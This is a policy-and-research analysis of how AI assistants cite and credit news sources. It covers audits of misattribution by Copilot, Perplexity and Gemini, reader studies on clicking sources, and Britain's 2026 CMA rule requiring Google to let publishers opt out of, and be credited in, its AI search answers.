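In an example from the toolkit, an assistant writes "The BBC reported in 2006 that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford" instead of putting a small number after the claim. In 2025, Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a news page from 2006. With the year in the sentence, a reader would have seen that the news was old without clicking anything. Copilot also said that NATO had 30 members, based on a CBC story from 2023, and the date would have given readers a reason to doubt that too.

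Naming sources helps most directly with credit, but only when the names are correct. Copilot attributed a statement about forest fires to an analysis by the German broadcaster ZDF, but it came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" above material that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from news agencies. Gemini credited "DW and other sources" without using anything from the German broadcaster DW. A sentence that names an outlet therefore needs a separate check of whether the outlet published the claim and whether it did the reporting itself or only repeated someone else's.

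Readers seem to want to know the names of sources. In a fact-checking experiment, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, removed these names from the evidence, and participants still tried to work out how reliable the sources were. But if a name raises acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount, the gap between the two stays the same and readers accept more errors. Dates are less likely to have this effect, because an old date counts against a claim about the present.

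### Outlets the reader has chosen

In 2025 Google introduced Preferred Sources, a setting that lets people pick outlets to see more often among the Top Stories in its search results. An assistant could offer a similar setting for the sources it uses in its answers. In the study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 17 of the 21 participants mentioned that they had no way to select or filter sources. One said she trusted her own ability to judge sources more than the assistant's. The participants were highly educated and had just used the products on their own subjects, so other people may care less about choosing sources.

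Contact and trust are good reasons for the setting. Readers already know the record of an outlet they have followed for years, and they may be more willing to open its pages.

The broadcasters' 2025 test was in effect a trial of this setting, since the journalists asked each assistant to use their own organisation's material where possible. The toolkit records that Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had published nothing on why people hate Tesla, though it had. Asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak. It also found no coverage by a Georgian broadcaster of whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. An assistant that favours chosen outlets needs to say when they have nothing relevant and then look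 elsewhere.

People may also choose outlets they agree with and then check less. Participants in a study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues clicked on an average of 0.5 sources per question when the answers supported the side they already favoured, compared with 1.7 when the answers supported the other side. A setting that brings more answers people agree with could therefore make them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

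### If readers won't click

Several of these designs require readers to act, which most don't do. In Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' study, participants were told to explore, but they clicked on about one source per question with the AI products and four with Google. The AI products cited only three sources on average, which explains part of the difference. If readers click when they doubt an answer, as they seemed to in Ding and colleagues' experiment, a design that requires a click helps least with wrong answers that sound right.

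The experiment by Warren and colleagues suggests that the effort of leaving the page accounts for some of this. They asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research, and put two evidence documents in boxes on the same screen. Participants relied on the evidence consistently, whether the system was right or wrong and whether it was certain or not. In early trials, people read the evidence so closely that they often ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the task and added a time limit. This was a paid test of judgement, so it doesn't show that someone looking up a recipe would open the boxes. Participants used the evidence less when the system explained its verdict, and those who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations.

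Designs that need no click reach everybody, which isn't always an advantage. In He and Liu's first experiment, people with the sidebar moved further towards agreeing with the proposal they had researched, such as universal health care, than people who saw no sources. The researchers tested many such effects, so this one could be due to chance. If it is real, the visible sources may have persuaded people who didn't examine them. The experiment didn't vary the accuracy of the answers, so it can't show whether people were right to be persuaded.

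*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on reliance, distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to check from cues that make it look more authoritative or complete. A row of newspaper names beside an answer can do both, because it makes checking easier for the few readers who open the articles and adds authority for everyone else. The names help those other readers only to the extent that the articles support the claims, so an assistant that shows sources prominently has more need to check them first.

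## Britain's rule on crediting publishers in Google's AI answers

On 3 June 2026, Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI answers and to credit the pages it does use. Most companies decide for themselves how their AI answers credit sources. Google had until 3 December to comply, but has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages.

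### Why the rule applies only to Google

Under a 2024 Act, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" if it has substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity. The status allows the CMA to impose rules on how the company behaves, without finding that it has broken the law. The CMA gave Google this status for general search in October 2025. The European Commission is instead investigating whether Google's use of online content for AI was anticompetitive.

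The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* contains the terms and runs until October 2030. It defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so it protects a plumber's site as well as a newspaper's, wherever the owner lives. But it covers only the answers Google shows to people in the United Kingdom.

The opt-out extends to the Gemini assistant, but the duty to credit sources covers only AI Overviews and AI Mode. In its January *Consultation* (2026), the CMA said it expected competition from other assistants to make Google credit sources well in Gemini. The broadcasters' 2025 test gives some reason to doubt this, because Gemini already had plenty of competitors then but often gave no link to a specific page. The rule would not have applied to Gemini's answer about Elon Musk, and it doesn't apply to ChatGPT, Copilot or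 Perplexity at all.

### Leaving the AI answers without leaving search

Publishers could already keep their pages out of Google's AI answers, but only by damaging their place in ordinary search.

| Control | Keeps a page out of AI Overviews and AI Mode | Effect on the page's ordinary listing |
|---|---|---|
| "noindex" tag | Yes | The page disappears from Google |
| "nosnippet" tag | Yes | The link stays but loses the text beneath it |
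| Google-Extended | No (it covers Gemini and other products outside search) | None |
| Control required by the new rule | Yes | Google may not penalise the page |

Publishers lose much of their traffic when their links appear without text underneath. Google's own research, published in 2019 when it was opposing a European copyright law, found that showing less of publishers' content cut their traffic by 45%. The CMA concluded that publishers had no real choice.

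The new controls must cover both training and grounding (giving a model retrieved pages to base its answer on). A publisher must be able to withdraw a single directory of its site or, from March, a single page. Google may not rank a publisher lower for opting out, and the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* add that the publisher should keep the text under its links. Google may still advertise the benefits of staying in, or pay a publisher to do so. It doesn't have to remove material from models it has already trained. It may not pay someone else to copy a site that has opted out, but it may use open datasets that contain the same pages if their makers obtained them legally.

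Publishers also need information to decide whether to leave. Google must explain in plain terms how it uses their pages and what each control does. It must also report how often their content appears in AI features, how many people click on it, and what percentage do. Google must report these figures separately from those for ordinary results, but it may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

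Google must also identify which visits came from AI features, so that publishers can see in their own records whether those visitors stay or subscribe. This could settle the argument over Google's claim of "higher-quality clicks", which Agarwal and Sen could test only in part because they couldn't see purchases. In its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA preferred this approach to a quality score from Google, which publishers would have trusted less.

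### What counts as proper credit

The CMA's notice requires Google to "take reasonable steps" to ensure that publishers' content in AI search features is attributed clearly and accurately, and that users have a clear means to access it. In doing so, Google may consider "broader end-user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity". It must also publish an explanation of how it meets this duty and how it ensures and measures the factual accuracy of its answers.

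Under the CMA's notes, Google would comply mostly by explaining its practices. It should say how it chooses which pages to credit, how it monitors whether the credits are accurate, how a publisher can find mistakes, and what it does about factual errors. The notes set no minimum number or size of links and no acceptable error rate, and the CMA accepts in them that AI answers can't always be completely accurate. Google may take a different approach if it can show that it meets the terms of the notice.

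The January draft was stricter in some respects. It called for "sufficient" attribution of pages that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, and its notes referred to metrics for factual accuracy. The CMA dropped the metrics partly because figures for Google alone would not allow a comparison with its rivals, and partly because it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate. The test of false stories that NPR and NewsGuard ran that summer offers a little such evidence, since the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Outside auditors can compare Google with its rivals without its help, but they can't see how Google measures its own errors.

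Google would clearly fall short of the rule if it did nothing about answers without links, or about links to pages that don't contain the claim. But the rule might allow it to credit a page that repeats another publisher's reporting. Claude, for example, credited Toronto Life with facts from the Toronto Star's report on Cloverdale Mall, and the cited page did contain them. If Google did the same, it could argue that it had accurately credited the page it used. The duty concerns the content that Google collected, and neither the notice nor the notes require it to find out who reported something first.

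### The regulator's reasons

The CMA expects readers to benefit because publishers that keep more of their income can produce more and better material, and because AI services should improve if Google's rivals compete with it on more equal terms. It also expects clear credit to help readers judge what they read. In its consultation document, the CMA describes AI answers as automated and derivative, and says good attribution helps people understand that the answers may need checking.

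The regulator expects the opt-out to improve attribution. If publishers can opt out without losing much, Google has to treat them well enough to keep them, and inaccurate or inconspicuous credits give them a reason to leave. But the regulator doubted that this would be enough, given Google's size and how quickly its AI features change, so it also required Google to credit publishers.

The CMA has strong evidence that AI answers reduce clicks. In Google's own randomised trial, clicks to publishers' sites fell when an AI Overview appeared. The CMA removed the size of the fall from the published document, but Agarwal and Sen's experiment also found a fall. The trial's result is hard to reconcile with Google's public complaints about outside research. The CMA also collected data from 13 news and press publishers and found that Google supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other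 outside sources together.

The evidence that better attribution would bring readers back is much weaker. The consultation document associates inconspicuous credits with low click-through, but the sources it cites are mainly publishers' replies to the regulator's questions. One publisher complained that links appeared only sporadically and were easy to miss. These publishers know their traffic well, but they also want more prominent links, and none of the published replies describes an experiment that varied the links. Google told the regulator that it experiments with prominence and has to balance the interests of users and publishers. Google may therefore have the best evidence on this question.

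### Objections from Google and from publishers

In its public reply to the consultation in March, Google (2026) supported the aims of fairness and publisher choice but disputed much of the detail. According to the CMA's decision, Google said that controls for single pages would force it to crawl sites constantly and make search inconsistent for users. The CMA saw no evidence that more crawling would be necessary, and Google later agreed that it could build the controls in nine months.

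Google argued that it already had every incentive to credit sources, and that the rule could worsen search and even reduce publishers' clicks. It also said it couldn't reliably determine which pages had made a "significant contribution" to an answer, and might have to display dozens of irrelevant or unreliable ones. That objection is reasonable because a model blends several passages with what it learned in training. The regulator dropped the phrase "significant contribution", which leaves Google more freedom to decide whom to credit.

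Google also complained that it would face heavier restrictions than its close rivals in AI. It does, and the law is designed to work this way, because only Google has the power over search that led the CMA to act. But the rule doesn't protect readers who put the same question to another company's assistant.

Many publishers wanted a stronger rule. Some argued that Google should have to ask permission before using their work in AI answers, instead of leaving them to object. Several wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler without relying on Google to honour a setting. According to the CMA, Google put the direct cost of separate crawlers at more than £150 million a year. The CMA judged that better controls would be about as effective and much cheaper.

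The main complaint was about money. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, and the consumer group Which? (2026) were among those that urged the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. Credit earns a newspaper money only if it brings visitors or makes readers remember the paper's name. Respondents Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen pointed to Europe, where publishers gained a legal right to refuse the use of their content or charge for it, but lacked the bargaining power to benefit much from it. The CMA accepts that an opt-out won't solve everything, but says its rule helps publishers negotiate. It has promised further measures on "a fair exchange of value" if they prove necessary.

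The European Publishers Council asked for prominent and measurable credit, but the final rule does not explicitly guarantee that credit will be either. Rights-holders gave the decision a lukewarm welcome, as the title of the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* suggests.

### Whether it adds competition

Other commentators considered the wider search market as well as publishers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026) predicted that the regulator's proposals as a whole would fail to promote fair dealing and open choices among search providers. Which? supported the measures as first steps but wanted further measures to open the market.

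The publisher rule does little to give readers another place to search. The CMA says the rule will help Google's rivals by "levelling the playing field" on access to content, because Google could previously use its position in search to obtain material for AI that competitors had to negotiate for. That may help rivals build better assistants, but people still have to find those assistants and switch to them.

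A separate proposal would address switching more directly by making users of Google's Chrome browser on desktop computers and iPhones choose from up to 12 search providers, with AI assistants eligible (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*). The proposal was still under consultation in the autumn. If it works, some readers will move from AI Overviews, which the attribution duty covers, to assistants the duty doesn't cover.

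### What Google has changed

On the day of the decision, Google began testing a switch that removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode. The switch is in Search Console, the free service site owners use to manage how Google treats their pages. Press Gazette reported Google as saying that sites that opt out "will not receive traffic or impressions" from its AI features, and that the choice is not a ranking signal elsewhere in search.

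At first, only some British site owners had the switch to opt out of Google's AI search. In November, *Google lets us opt out of Ai Search. But why would we?* (Rand, 2026) described it as a choice for British website owners generally. Google plans to offer it worldwide, according to Mediaweek's *UK publishers win Google AI search opt-out*. *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that in October Google clarified its instructions on when the setting for one part of a site overrides the setting for the whole site.

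At the same time, Google introduced reports that showed site owners how often their pages appeared in AI features. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* found no click figures among the data that Google listed. A publisher with only those reports in June therefore couldn't tell how many visits its appearances brought, or how many visits it would lose by opting out.

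*Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Google agreed to add clearer credits and links. Google has also begun to place Top Stories, its selection of news headlines, inside AI Overviews. *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) notes that this coincided with the release of the opt-out. Headlines there could bring news sites more visits than small links do. If outlets that opt out lose their place among the headlines, they could also lose more visits by leaving.

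Nobody seems to have published figures yet on how many sites have opted out. Google has to give the CMA data on how much each control is used, and the CMA expects to have Google publish at least a summary of its compliance reports.

### Clearer links that few people open

The rule is unlikely to restore much of the lost traffic through links alone. The Pew Research Center found that people clicked less often on pages with summaries than on pages without them. If the summaries caused that whole gap, people would have to click the links inside them in about 7% of visits, instead of 1%, to close it. Making links more visible doesn't guarantee more visits, either. In He and Liu's second experiment, people opened the most sources when a button hid the list.

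Clearer credit could still benefit publishers whose links nobody opens. A reader who sees the Toronto Star's name beside a good answer can remember it and visit its site later.

But a more visible name can also make people believe a wrong answer. Li and Aral found that links raised trust slightly even when one of them was bad. So the requirement that credits be accurate matters more to readers than the requirement that they be clear. Google can make credits clear by redesigning a page, and anyone can see whether it has. To check their accuracy, someone has to open the cited pages and compare them with the answers, as Xu and colleagues did for AI Overviews.

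The CMA says it may assess attribution by counting links or by gathering evidence on users' trust. Both are poor measures, because an answer with ten links can misreport all ten pages, and greater trust is an improvement only if the answers have become more accurate. A better measure would be how often the cited pages support the claims they are cited for. As long as Google treats Britain differently from countries without the rule, researchers could run the same searches in both and compare the results.

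### Who leaves, and what remains

A publisher that opts out alone gains little. As Agarwal and Sen pointed out, its link still appears below a summary that Google can write from other pages. It also loses any clicks the summary was sending. Many publishers opting out together could make Google's answers noticeably worse and give it a reason to pay, but each would do better by staying while the others left. Letting publishers opt out single pages may help. A newspaper could withhold an exclusive investigation, which no rival can replace, and leave its weather page in.

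Other sites might still repeat the investigation, as they probably did with much of the paywalled reporting that assistants covered in the Canadian audit. An opt-out covers a publisher's pages but not the facts in them, so a newspaper could opt its article out and still see its findings in an AI Overview, credited to another outlet.

Which sites opt out matters to readers who keep using the summaries. Rand, who advises companies on marketing, sees a case for opting out for news publishers and others whose content is their product, but little reason for a manufacturer to do so, since it wants Google to know about its expertise. A site that a political network funds to influence voters has no reason to opt out either. If publishers follow these incentives, the remaining pages will more often belong to somebody with something to sell or a cause to promote. Poor-quality sites funded by advertising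 might also opt out, which would raise the average quality of the pages that remain.

The earlier worked example, which uses invented figures, shows how much opt-outs could reduce accuracy. In one case, 70% of an assistant's claims came from sources that are right 95% of the time and the rest from sources that are right 70% of the time, so the sources were right 87.5% of the time overall. The assistant was faithful to them in 80% of cases and right half the time in the others, so about 80% of its claims were right (0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.5). If opt-outs cut the stronger sources' share to 40%, the sources are right 80% of the time and 74% of the assistant's claims are right (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), even though the assistant is just as faithful as before. An audit that checked only whether pages supported the claims would miss this drop.

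The effect could be large in news. In IPPR's analysis, AI Overviews relied heavily on the BBC, while ChatGPT, which the BBC has tried to block, made little use of it. The CMA accepted that withdrawals from training could affect quality, but it expected little harm because Google has a very large index and can pay for content. A large index is only partly reassuring, since the other pages on a story may be worse.

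Opting out can protect an outlet's reputation by giving Google fewer chances to put the outlet's name beside a mistake. The CMA also offers this remedy to publishers whose work Google misreports. It declined to require a complaints process, saying that complaints could come from a sizeable fraction of the billions of sites in Google's index, and pointed out that a publisher can withdraw the affected page. But the publisher first has to discover the mistake, and withdrawing the page doesn't correct it for anyone who has already read it. Later readers may get an answer based on a less informed source, with no sign that the original article is missing.
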